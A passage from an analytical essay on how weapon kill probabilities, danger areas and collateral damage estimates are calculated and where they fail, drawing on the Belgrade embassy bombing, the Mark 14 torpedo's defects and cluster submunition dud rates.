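But suppose the entire miss comes from wrong coordinates, and both bombs use the same ones. They will land in the same place. In 21 per cent of attacks that place is more than 15 m from the target, and both bombs are wasted. In the other 79 per cent the second bomb helps only if the first is a dud. The chance of success is 0.79 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 78 per cent:

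| Bombs | All errors independent | Aim error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 92% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |
| 4 | 99% | 79% |

If the bombs share an aim error, dropping more of them cannot raise the kill probability above 79 per cent. If they also shared a defect, so that either all of them worked or none did, the probability would stay at 71 per cent.

In most attacks, the error is partly shared and partly independent. Wang, Moten and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit Exact Solution of Damage Probability for Multiple Weapons against a Unitary Target*, split the miss into a dependent error, which moves every weapon the same way, and independent errors, which differ for each weapon. If each kind accounts for half the variance in the example, two bombs succeed about 89 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the result for fully independent errors than for a fully shared one,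 so a moderate shared error may only slightly reduce the chance that a pair of bombs succeeds. A planner still has to know that the shared error is moderate, and the kill probability for one bomb doesn't show this, because it is 71 per cent however the error divides.

As with artillery, an observer can help by correcting the aim before the second attack. Taking the coordinates for each bomb from a separate source would also help, provided the sources don't share an error.

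### What the number leaves to the planner

Targeting guidance for weaponeers describes a kill probability as a long-run average. Even if the manual's figure of 0.71 were exactly right, five or fewer of ten independent attacks would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. One week's results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence of whether the manual is right.

A target with a lower damage probability can be the better choice. The guidance gives the example of two aircraft parks. An attack has a damage probability of 0.70 at the first, which holds 10 aircraft, and 0.40 at the second, which holds 30. On average, an attack would destroy 7 aircraft at the first and 12 at the second, so, other things being equal, the planner should choose the second.

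The result also depends heavily on what the planner enters, including the type of target, how hard it is, and details of the attack such as the aircraft's altitude, speed and dive angle. Under the guidance, these details must match the way crews will actually fly. By fiscal 2018, according to DOT&E, the software could estimate the accuracy of satellite-guided weapons for a particular time and place. That estimate is a better input than one figure for all occasions, but it still describes the planned attack. If cloud or ground fire forces the crew to release the bomb from another height, the calculation no longer applies as it stands.

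Like a CEP, a kill probability does not account for identification error. Roland Bernier, another of the Aberdeen analysts in Klopcic and Reed's collection, notes that most vulnerability analyses assume the attacker has already detected and hit the target.

Planners can learn to use the software without studying the methods behind it. *Weaponeering*, a short course from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), covers the methods, their assumptions and their limits, but not how to operate the software. Its past students include serving members of all the armed forces. A planner who wants to know why the software gave a kill probability of 0.71 can take the course or ask someone who has.

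### Checking the figures against combat

The best test of a kill probability would be to compare it with results in war, but targeting guidance acknowledges that combat data are hard to collect. Aircrews work under pressure and don't follow test plans, and afterwards analysts can recover very little of the information they need. Test firings can supply some of it if testers allow for combat conditions, and analysts have to extrapolate the rest. The guidance warns that planners who ignore these complications will expect too much of their weapons.

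The Pentagon has since tried to fill the gap. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2023 the group used automated tools to collect more than 90,000 "strike products" from the American commands for the Middle East, Africa and Europe. One strike may produce several of these records, so the figure is not a count of strikes. The group stores them in a database, partly so that analysts can check the weaponeering software against real attacks. By fiscal 2025 it was gathering mission reports, graphics, planning data and video, and developing links to tools that would extract strike information from operational chat logs.

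The records are the right material for checking damage predictions, but DOT&E does not report how often the predicted damage matched what analysts later observed. The comparison is difficult even with the records, because a video can show a bomb hitting a roof without showing whether the machinery inside still works.

The evidence can cover one part of the calculation and not another, as it did for the American attack on Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* quotes the test office's finding that the 14 heavy penetrating bombs guided accurately to their aim points and functioned as intended. That is evidence of delivery accuracy and reliability, but it doesn't establish how much damage the bombs did underground, which depends on what was there and how well the planners had modelled it.

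The group knows its manuals still have gaps. DOT&E's chapter for fiscal 2025 describes an interim tool for attacks on surface ships, with submarines to follow, and a handbook for several ships and other maritime targets that the group's inventory doesn't yet cover. Tests were under way to predict when a missile will start a fire inside a ship and what damage debris from the missile's body will do. The next generation of the main software could handle some buildings, people and equipment, but developers were still adding bridges, bunkers and runways. Other work covered interference with satellite guidance, as well as debris and buried explosions, which matter for estimates of collateral damage.

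While this work was still unfinished, the group's tools and data supported commanders in more than 500 strike packages that year. DOT&E counts about 3,600 weapons in three operations alone, two against the Houthis in Yemen and one against Iran.

*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the American watchdog organisation POGO, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the test office, which oversees the group, by more than half in a memorandum of 27 May 2025. It is unclear whether this has affected the manuals. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers only about four months after the memorandum, and its chapter on the group doesn't mention the cuts. The group prepared seven special analyses for current operations in fiscal 2025, down from 13 in fiscal 2023, but trained more than 450 students, up from just over 300. Shifts in what the commands asked for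 could explain both changes.

The group has extended the idea of an effectiveness manual well beyond bombs. Its fiscal 2025 tools include software that estimates the effects of lasers, high-power microwaves, cyber attacks and jamming. The laser tool downloads weather data for the location, because the air weakens the beam. DOT&E lists no equivalent for AI-enabled weapons, although one may exist elsewhere or be secret. Such a manual would also need figures for identification error for each kind of object the weapon might encounter, under different operating conditions.

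## Danger areas and collateral damage estimates

Analysts also use the data behind a kill probability to protect people who are not the target. If they know how far a weapon may miss and how far its fragments fly, they can work out how far away people need to be. American forces set such distances for people around training ranges, friendly troops near a strike and civilians near a target, and they accept a very different risk for each group.

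### Danger zones on training ranges

The strictest limit applies in training. Under the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), the chance that a round or hazardous fragment escapes its danger zone should be no more than one in a million, whether the weapon is fired from the ground or released from an aircraft.

The first part of the zone allows for scatter. The 155 mm howitzer in Lebegern's example has a probable error in range of 19 m at 6,000 m. If the errors follow the normal distribution, one round in a million lands more than 7.25 probable errors, or 138 m, from the mean point of impact. The same calculation gives 370 m with Lebegern's accuracy figure of 51 m, which also includes the error in the mean point of impact itself. If the shell's fragments can fly 500 m, the zone has to reach about 870 m beyond the target.

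Danger zones for weapons aimed directly at a target include extra ground on either side, because bullets and shells ricochet. The services use two basic shapes for these zones, the "cone" and the "batwing", and the batwing contains more of the ricochets. Marines must use the batwing for exercises in which the shooters move as they fire. Zones for bombs and missiles released from aircraft also allow for weapons that fail, or that enter the ground or water and come out again.

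A round's speed, shape and weight limit how far it can go, and fragments slow down quickly in air, so a danger area can be drawn without predicting where each round will land. It only has to cover nearly all the places a round could reach. If a range fired 100,000 rounds a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping the area, there would be one escape every ten years on average.

Test firing alone could hardly confirm a figure that small, because testers would have to fire about three million rounds without an escape to be 95 per cent confident of it. The services derive the zones from computer models and laboratory data, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well the models predict very rare events. Real escapes provide a check. If a round leaves an approved zone, the range must stop firing that weapon and munition until investigators find the cause. If the crew followed the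 rules and the ammunition worked properly, the commander must report the escape to the weapon's manager.

The zones do not account for human error. A crew that points its gun the wrong way can put a round outside the zone even if the gun, shell and calculation are sound. The services rely on trained crews, working safety equipment and published firing procedures to prevent this.

Commanders have some freedom to accept more risk. The senior commander of an Army installation or the commander of a Marine one decides what level of containment is acceptable for weapons released from aircraft. A commander can also let gun crews and the controllers of air strikes into a danger zone after a risk assessment. A request to waive the Army's rules needs a legal review and goes up to an Assistant Secretary of the Army. The whole regulation is only advisory for units in combat.

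### Friendly troops near a strike

Soldiers who call for an air strike may be a few hundred metres from the enemy and unable to move back. American doctrine for close air support sets "risk estimate distances" for them, at which each soldier has a 0.1 per cent probability of incapacitation.

The figure assumes a soldier lying down in winter clothing and a helmet. "Incapacitated" means unable to take part in an assault within five minutes of the explosion, so the figure excludes soldiers who are wounded but can still fight.

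A strike inside this distance is "danger close". The commander of the troops on the ground may accept the extra risk by giving his or her initials, which the controller passes to the aircraft. The decision therefore rests with someone who can weigh the danger from the bomb against the danger from the enemy. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2022 the group behind the weaponeering tools improved the calculation of these distances.

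### Five levels of analysis for civilians

Civilians near a target seldom have helmets or warning, and nobody asks them to accept the risk. American planners estimate the danger to them with a standard method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out in detail. This edition is public but no longer current. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) for the five-day course that qualifies analysts cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

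The analyst draws an area around the target and looks for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there are some, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, where the area is usually smaller but the attack is subject to more restrictions:

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Limit on the risk | Restriction on the attack |
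|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon | Under 10% chance of a serious wound | None |
| 2 | Any guided weapon of a general type | Same | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same | That warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Civilians are inside buildings | Under 1% structural damage | Bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target |
| 5 | Some civilians may be hurt | A casualty limit in the rules of engagement | Often a set time of day |

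The 10 per cent limit applies to the chance that a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform is badly wounded. The limit on a training range is far stricter, but it applies to the chance that anything dangerous escapes. The Joint Chiefs do not allow planners to use the method for live-fire training because it accepts more risk than training should.

The limit at Level 4 is harder to interpret. The Joint Chiefs give it in one passage as less than 1 per cent structural damage, and in others as less than a 1 per cent probability of structural damage. These are different quantities, as are the average disability of wounded soldiers and their chance of being disabled, which analysts had confused.

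Level 4 also assumes that people indoors suffer mainly from collapsing structures and debris. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that nobody had characterised blast debris, although it had proved a significant hazard in operations. By fiscal 2022, according to DOT&E, testers were detonating munitions inside buildings and underground to measure the debris, and analysts were using the results to update the tools.

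### What an effects radius means

The analyst draws the area using a distance called the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the warhead's effects with an allowance for error. The allowance covers delivery error, the radius around the aim point within which 90 per cent of weapons land, and target location error, the equivalent figure for mistakes in the target's coordinates. Analysts combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

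A bomb with a CEP of 10 m has a 90 per cent chance of landing within about 18 m of its aim point. If the target's location has a 90 per cent error of 10 m, the combined 90 per cent error is √(18² + 10²) ≈ 21 m. If the chance of a serious wound falls to 10 per cent at 200 m from the explosion, adding the 21 m gives an effects radius of about 221 m.

A person standing 221 m from the aim point faces the full 10 per cent risk only if the bomb misses by 21 m in their direction, and a lower risk if it lands on the aim point. The tables are also cautious because they assume the least accurate guidance system for guided weapons and their values are rounded up. People outside the area can still be hurt when the estimate is "low", because one bomb in ten lands outside the allowance for error even when everything works.

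At Level 5, the analyst stops looking for a clear area and estimates casualties:

casualties = (affected floor area / 1,000) × people per 1,000 sq ft × casualty factor

If half of a two-storey house measuring 50 ft by 40 ft lies inside the radius, 2,000 sq ft of floor is affected. If the population table gives five people per 1,000 sq ft at night, ten people are in the affected part. The casualty factor is 1 if any of the house lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half. The estimate is therefore ten casualties in the first case and three, after rounding up, in the second, and moving the aim point by a metre could change it from one to the other.

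With one person per 1,000 sq ft by day, the estimate for the house in the inner half would be two civilian casualties. If the rules of engagement set a limit of five, the analyst would call the strike "low" and add "day attack only". So a "low" estimate at Level 5 can include civilian casualties. If the estimate is above the limit at all times of day, the strike is "high" and needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

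The Pentagon dropped this casualty limit from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who argues that having such a figure at least forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept. A limit can also make a rough estimate look more exact than it is. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present these estimates as precise casualty counts.

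### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and changes that the crew makes to its tactics from collateral damage estimates. If 2 per cent of guided bombs lost their guidance and flew well wide, about ten of every 500 dropped after a "low" estimate would land outside the area that the estimate covered. On a training range, the danger area for the same bomb would have allowed for such failures.

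The method also leaves out passers-by whom planners can't predict, such as people in cars or on foot. Level 4 assumes civilians are indoors partly because nobody can forecast where these people will be. Analysts do have to count crowds they can foresee, such as those at a football match or a parade. A photograph of an empty street taken last week is weak evidence that the street will be empty during the strike.

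The method also leaves out damage from ammunition or fuel that the bomb sets off at the target. The tables assume rolling ground and soft soil, and on flat, open ground the effects can reach significantly farther. It excludes many weapons, including tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon. When time is short, an observer or aircrew may make a quick estimate in the field, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method.

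Defense Daily also published an argument that the model should be recalibrated against real strikes, because it may overestimate civilian casualties in some cases and underestimate them in others. Recalibration could improve the radii and the population figures, but it would not help if the target were misidentified.

Before drawing any area, the analyst must first confirm that somebody has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops. Identifying the target is not the analyst's job, and the 2015 edition reworded the first question to make this clearer. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the earlier edition, defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. It gives no percentage for this certainty, although the later steps use limits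 of 10 and 1 per cent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The estimation method assumes that the target has been identified correctly. It is reasonable to handle identification separately, since a fragment table can't show who is in a building, but this means that a "low" estimate, like a kill probability, does not account for identification error.

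### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs struck the coordinates the crew had received. Three Chinese journalists died and about 20 other people were injured.

The United States called the bombing a mistake. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, explained it to the Chinese government in Beijing in June, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, to a congressional committee in July. By their account, the CIA had meant to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied arms. An officer had its street address but not its coordinates, and tried to work out its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. He picked a building about 300 m from the right one.

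Later checks did not catch the error. The embassy had moved to the site a few years earlier, but the databases the reviewers used did not show it there. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues so, but the strike went ahead.

The Chinese government called this explanation unconvincing and refused to accept that the bombing was a mistake. Chinese officials argued that the embassy was clearly marked and well known, and that American intelligence almost certainly knew where it was. The United States apologised and later paid compensation, which China accepted while still rejecting the explanation.

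Ordinary scatter can't explain why the bombs hit the embassy. With a CEP of 10 m and normally distributed errors, only about one bomb in 34 million would land more than 50 m from its aim point, and the intended building was some 300 m away. But the bombs' accuracy can't settle the dispute over whether the building was chosen by mistake or deliberately, because they would have landed in the same place either way. Better guidance would only have made a hit on the embassy more certain.

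The later American rules, set out in the Joint Staff briefing, put embassies in the most sensitive category of protected sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require planners to locate protected sites as accurately as targets. That would have helped only if someone had entered the embassy's new address. Otherwise, an analyst would have drawn the danger area around the embassy but labelled the building an arms agency. At Level 5, the analyst might then have entered the low number of people expected in an office building at night, while diplomats and journalists were asleep inside.

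## Fuze reliability in the Mark 14 torpedo and in cluster submunitions

The bombs that struck the embassy worked as designed, but the United States said they hit the wrong building. American submarine crews in 1942 attacked the right ships, but their Mark 14 torpedoes ran underneath, blew up early or hit the hull without exploding. The reliability figure in a kill probability usually comes from tests, and the Mark 14's tests left out the conditions that made it fail. A reliability figure can also mislead after thousands of live explosions, as happened with cluster weapons, which scatter small bombs over an area.

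### Many test runs and two live shots

The Mark 14 was the newest American submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed it for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and had run it many times on its test range, but hardly ever with a live warhead. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, which a technical history from the Naval Submarine League compares to the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine.

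To save torpedoes and targets, testers set the torpedo to pass beneath the target ship and replaced its warhead with an exercise head that made it float at the end of its run. In *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, Cox (2017), the head of the Navy's history office, adds that an upward-pointing camera replaced the magnetic sensor. The Navy counted the test as a success if the torpedo went under the ship. Cox says the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war.

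The magnetic sensor was part of the Mark 6 exploder, the device that set off the warhead. A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the Mark 6 used that distortion to detonate the warhead beneath the keel, where the hull had no armour. It could also fire on contact. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history, reports that in May 1926 the new exploder sank an old submarine with its first shot. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* records two shots that month, one of which passed under the submarine without exploding. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* also counts two tests, and neither account records any more before the war. One success in two attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 99 per cent.

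The bureau kept the magnetic exploder secret even from the fleet until the summer of 1941, so crews had no chance to find its faults in exercises. In 1939 Newport reported premature explosions that it couldn't explain, and a visiting physicist identified four causes in about a week. He also told the bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The bureau ordered corrections, which its own history describes as inadequate.

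### Running too deep

A torpedo controls its depth by measuring water pressure, which rises with depth. The Mark 14's designers put the sensor near the tail. Water flowing past the tail of a fast torpedo exerts less pressure than still water at the same depth, so the sensor gave too shallow a reading and the torpedo steered down. The error grows with the square of the speed. According to the Naval Submarine League, the flow at 45 knots adds pressure at the nose equal to 88 feet of seawater. If the sensor reads low by a ninth of that amount, the torpedo runs about 10 feet too deep.

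Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head, but the recorder, like the torpedo's depth control, measured pressure. Water flowing past the torpedo happened to lower the pressure there by almost the same amount as at the tail, so the recorder showed the torpedo running at the depth the testers had set. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water couldn't reveal the fault, because it was accurate there. Weight added to the error, because the bureau had increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds and the exercise heads no longer matched the heavier warheads.

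There had been warnings. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to measure their depth directly, but when the nets gave a different depth from the recorder, the testers trusted the recorder. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its practice torpedoes malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their heads in water 90 feet deep, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

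Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the submarine commands did not hear of it until the following spring. By then crews suspected a larger error. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the South West Pacific, had a fishing net hung in Frenchman Bay, Australia, and on 20 June 1942 his crews fired at it from 850 yards. WW2DB's *20 Jun 1942* records that a torpedo from USS Skipjack, set to run at 10 feet, went through the net at 25 feet. An article from the Naval Submarine League gives errors of 11 to 15 feet for the series.

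The bureau objected on technical grounds, and Lockwood repeated the tests. On 18 July USS Saury fired four more torpedoes set for 10 feet. One missed the net and the other three went through at 21 feet. On 1 August the bureau confirmed that the torpedoes ran 10 feet too deep. Cox writes that Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes by the time of the net tests.

Saury's three torpedoes all ran too deep by about the same amount, so crews could correct the error by setting their torpedoes 10 feet shallower, without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

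### Exploding too early

The depth error had hidden a fault in the magnetic exploder. Early in 1942 the bureau suggested setting magnetic torpedoes to pass 10 feet below the target's keel. Because they ran 10 feet too deep, they passed 20 feet below it, often too far for the exploder to work. When crews corrected the depth, the torpedoes entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short.

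Crews believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early. The bureau studied the same crews' combat reports and put the share at no more than 2 per cent. Defense Media Network counts 1,442 torpedoes fired by American submarines in the Pacific in 1942, so the crews' estimate would mean about 144 early explosions that year, and the bureau's at most about 29. Periscope observations could hardly settle the dispute, because an early explosion can look like a hit. Crews also overestimated their successes. The Navy credited them with 211 sinkings in 1942, but post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced the number to 109.

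On 9 April 1943 USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox says seven would have hit but exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had better evidence than his captains' reports, because American codebreakers had intercepted Japanese messages that described premature explosions.

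Part of the trouble was that the bureau had tested the exploder at Newport, where the earth's magnetic field slopes at about 60 degrees to the horizontal. Near the magnetic equator the field is almost level. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field beneath a ship. These changes are sharpest where the field is steep, so the exploder worked less well in much of the Pacific. The bureau eventually issued a formula that allowed for magnetic latitude, but a captain also had to enter the target's course, width and draught, and how far the enemy had demagnetised the ship. He would have had to estimate most of these figures through a periscope.

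In the spring of 1943 the bureau suggested increasing the distance the torpedo travelled before its exploder armed from 450 to 700 yards, and claimed that this and other restrictions would make the torpedo 10 to 30 per cent more effective. Admiral King, the head of the Navy, found the longer distance unacceptable. On 24 June Admiral Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the exploder's magnetic feature. (The bureau's history dates the order to 24 July, but Cox, the U.S. Naval Institute and both Naval Submarine League accounts give June.) Submarines under a separate command in the South West Pacific kept using the feature for at least five more months.

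### Hits that did not explode

Crews now depended on the contact exploder, and it was faulty too. When the torpedo hit a ship, a spring had to drive a firing pin into a small explosive cap, at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. In a hard, square hit, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides or bent them, and the pin jammed or struck too weakly. The same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, which nearly doubled the forces on the exploder.

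On 24 July 1943 USS Tinosa attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. According to the patrol report of her captain, Lieutenant Commander Daspit, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, two of the first torpedoes exploded and stopped the ship. Daspit then fired nine more, one at a time, and recorded a hit with every one, but none exploded. One Naval Submarine League account gives eight shots at the stopped ship, fired from 850 yards at right angles to the hull. The eleventh torpedo of the day hit the tanker, turned and leapt out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. He fired 15 torpedoes in all and took his one remaining torpedo home for the base to examine.

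The base found nothing wrong with the torpedo. Lockwood then had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. Accounts differ on whether his men fired two or three, but one failed to explode, and they recovered it and took it apart. The firing pin had moved but hadn't struck the cap hard enough. To confirm this, they dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders onto a steel plate from 90 feet, and seven failed. The bureau's history gives the height as 900 feet, which must be a mistake. An object dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the speed of the torpedo, while one dropped from 900 feet would land at more than 140.

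If seven in ten square hits fail, nine in a row will all fail about 4 per cent of the time, so Tinosa was unlucky even with a torpedo this unreliable. According to the museum, her first torpedoes had exploded because they struck at an angle. Firing square to the hull, as captains were trained to do, made a dud more likely, and for a few weeks the Navy told crews to aim for glancing hits instead.

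The bureau's own tests in Chesapeake Bay gave the same result. Lockwood's men solved the problem quickly once they could open a dud and see how far the pin had moved. His workshops made a lighter firing pin, and the bureau combined it with a stronger spring. On 30 September 1943 USS Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 torpedoes that had the modified pins.

### How one fault hid another

An invented example shows how the three faults could last for almost two years. Suppose crews fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes at the sides of ships with the magnetic feature off, and seven in ten contact exploders fail. If 80 run too deep and pass underneath, 20 hit, of which 14 are duds and 6 explode. Most of the failures look like misses, so few people would suspect the exploder.

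| What the Navy has fixed | Torpedoes that hit | Duds | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| The exploder only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The depth only | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Fixing the depth increases the number of duds fivefold, even though the exploder is unchanged. An analyst who saw only the reports might think the exploder had got worse. Fixing the exploder first would raise explosions only from 6 to 20, so the crews would keep complaining.

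Faults could also compensate for each other. Some torpedoes that ran too deep to hit the side of a ship passed beneath it, where the magnetic exploder set them off. A captain who switched off the magnetic feature before anyone had fixed the depth would lose those hits. USS Sargo's captain fired 12 torpedoes at four ships on 24 December 1941 without a hit, and on the same patrol he ordered the feature switched off. The order, which got him into trouble, could not have helped a torpedo that was running under its target.

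The bureau had some reason to doubt the crews. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots and over 600 hits. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others in the same waters with fewer than 10 per cent, which suggested that the men were at fault. About 40 per cent of attacks were made at periscope depth between seven in the evening and six in the morning, when it was hard to judge a target's course and speed or see the result.

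The nine failures were only those that crews had recognised. A torpedo that hits without exploding usually looks like a miss, so most duds were never counted. The bureau's scepticism made the records less accurate. Cox writes that some captains secretly disconnected the magnetic feature and then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The Navy had relieved other captains of command for a lack of skill or aggression, in some cases deservedly.

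Admiral Blandy, the bureau's chief, later ordered the bureau never again to adopt a torpedo device as standard without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle. The German navy had found almost the same faults in its own torpedoes and court-martialled four senior officers.

### The M77 rocket submunition

Submunitions are the small bombs that a cluster weapon releases over its target. American testers had plenty of live-test data on them, because they exploded large numbers before accepting a batch. One type of artillery rocket carried 644 M77 submunitions. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Army fired a sample from each production lot of about 3,000 rockets and counted the duds. The Army's goal was a dud rate of 5 per cent or less.

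The dud rates varied from 2 to 23 per cent. More than half of the 133 lots in stock when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 had missed the goal. Testers had heated or chilled rockets from many of these lots before firing them, and the 23 per cent rate came from rockets cooled to −25°F, so it may not apply in a desert. But the Army had also restricted four lots because of high dud rates at normal temperatures.

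Crews usually fired all 12 rockets in a launcher, which carried 12 × 644 = 7,728 submunitions:

| Dud rate | Duds from one full launcher | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 | The limit the Pentagon set in 2008 |
| 5% | 386 | The Army's goal for the M77 |
| 16% | 1,236 | An example within the tested range |
| 23% | 1,777 | The worst rate among the lots the Army kept in use |

Testers found that in about half the duds they analysed, a screw had not loosened far enough to arm the fuze. A ribbon was supposed to shake the screw loose as the submunition tumbled through the air. If the screw took too long to loosen, the submunition began to spin in the direction that tightened it. About a fifth of the duds had landed at too shallow an angle. The fuze needed to strike a surface at 65 to 90 degrees, and wind gusts or uneven ground could make the angle shallower.

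The Army therefore had fair warning from the tests. From 1984 to 1989 half the lots it bought missed the goal, but it did not investigate until December 1989. Officials told GAO that the Army had expected to use the rocket to defend against a Soviet attack in Europe, where American soldiers would not have to cross the ground it hit. American soldiers did have to cross such ground in Kuwait and Iraq in 1991. American submunitions killed at least 25 US service members, 16 of whom, according to the Army, had handled them inappropriately. In its guidance, the Army told commanders to consider a weapon's effect on the target, but did not require them to consider the danger its duds might pose to their own troops.

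The Army kept no record of dud rates during that war, and later field evidence doesn't provide them either. Human Rights Watch reports that deminers in Lebanon cleared 57,271 M77 duds after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. That many duds could have come from about 249,000 submunitions at a dud rate of 23 per cent, or from more than 1.1 million at 5 per cent. The count shows that the danger was large, but we can't calculate the dud rate from it without knowing how many submunitions were fired.

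The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) reports that some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent for cluster weapons, while mine clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 per cent. The Pentagon gave Congress a rate of 5 per cent for the rocket that carries M77 submunitions, though Human Rights Watch points out that the Pentagon had previously cited higher rates for many of its cluster weapons.

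### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel designed the M85 submunition to leave fewer unexploded bomblets. It has an impact fuze and a self-destruct mechanism that should detonate it seconds later if the fuze fails. Manufacturers presented tests with failure rates as low as 1 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, says these tests persuaded Norway and many other countries to buy the M85.

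British forces fired 102,802 cluster submunitions in Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74 per cent would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, a rate of roughly 4 to 8 per cent, but nobody had kept systematic records.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) provides better evidence, from Lebanon. It draws on the experience of a former British bomb disposal officer, a Norwegian defence scientist and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not said how many shells it fired or where, so the researchers worked from what was left on the ground. Each shell held 49 submunitions and left behind an empty casing and a distinctive base. Searchers cleared a site above and below the surface, counted the duds and calculated from the shell parts how many submunitions had landed there.

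| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of the 392 submunitions were duds, or nearly 11 per cent. A dud rate of 1 per cent would have meant about four.

The main weakness is that clearance teams listed only places where they had found duds, so an area where every M85 exploded would never have appeared. This could exaggerate the average failure rate, and King and colleagues do not claim to have measured one for the whole country. But it can't reconcile the findings with the 1 per cent figure. If submunitions failed independently at that rate, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the one at Bafliyah did. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5 to 3 per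 cent at a different site after a brief visit, and expected a full search to find more duds.

King and colleagues also left out shells that opened too low or not at all, because they were testing the submunition, not the shell. At Bafliyah three other shells had failed in this way. Including them, 49 of the site's 196 submunitions were duds, or 25 per cent. The 12 per cent rate is more useful to an engineer who wants to improve the fuze, but the 25 per cent rate is more relevant to the farmer who owns the field.

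### Why the field rate was higher

Soft ground cushions the impact, and branches can catch the ribbon that keeps a submunition upright, leaving it armed and hanging in a tree. Old fuzes corrode, and the slow-burning powder in a self-destruct mechanism tends to age faster than other parts. Tired crews under fire sometimes set the carrier shell's fuze wrongly. Testers usually fire well-kept ammunition onto hard ground and have time to check everything, so their results include few of these failures.

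But these conditions explain little of the gap in Lebanon. The ground was mostly hard and lightly planted, the crews were professional, and the submunitions dated from 1990 and had been properly stored. King and colleagues expected the M85 to do worse elsewhere. When they examined duds, they found fuzes crushed as the submunitions left the shell, parts that had failed because the shell was spinning too fast, and damage from collisions or nearby explosions. Norwegian tests had shown that failures rose with the shell's spin rate, which depends on the propellant charge the gunners choose. A single test figure would not show that effect, just as Newport's tests did not show the effect of magnetic latitude.

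The self-destruct mechanism also gave less protection than it appeared to, because it could work only if the submunition had armed, and it used the same detonator as the impact fuze. Suppose the impact fuze fails on 5 per cent of armed submunitions and the backup fails on 10 per cent. If every submunition arms and the two fail independently, only 0.5 per cent will be duds. But if 10 per cent never arm, the backup cannot detonate them, and the dud rate is about 10.5 per cent. Tests on hard ground rarely trigger the backup, because the impact fuze nearly always works there.

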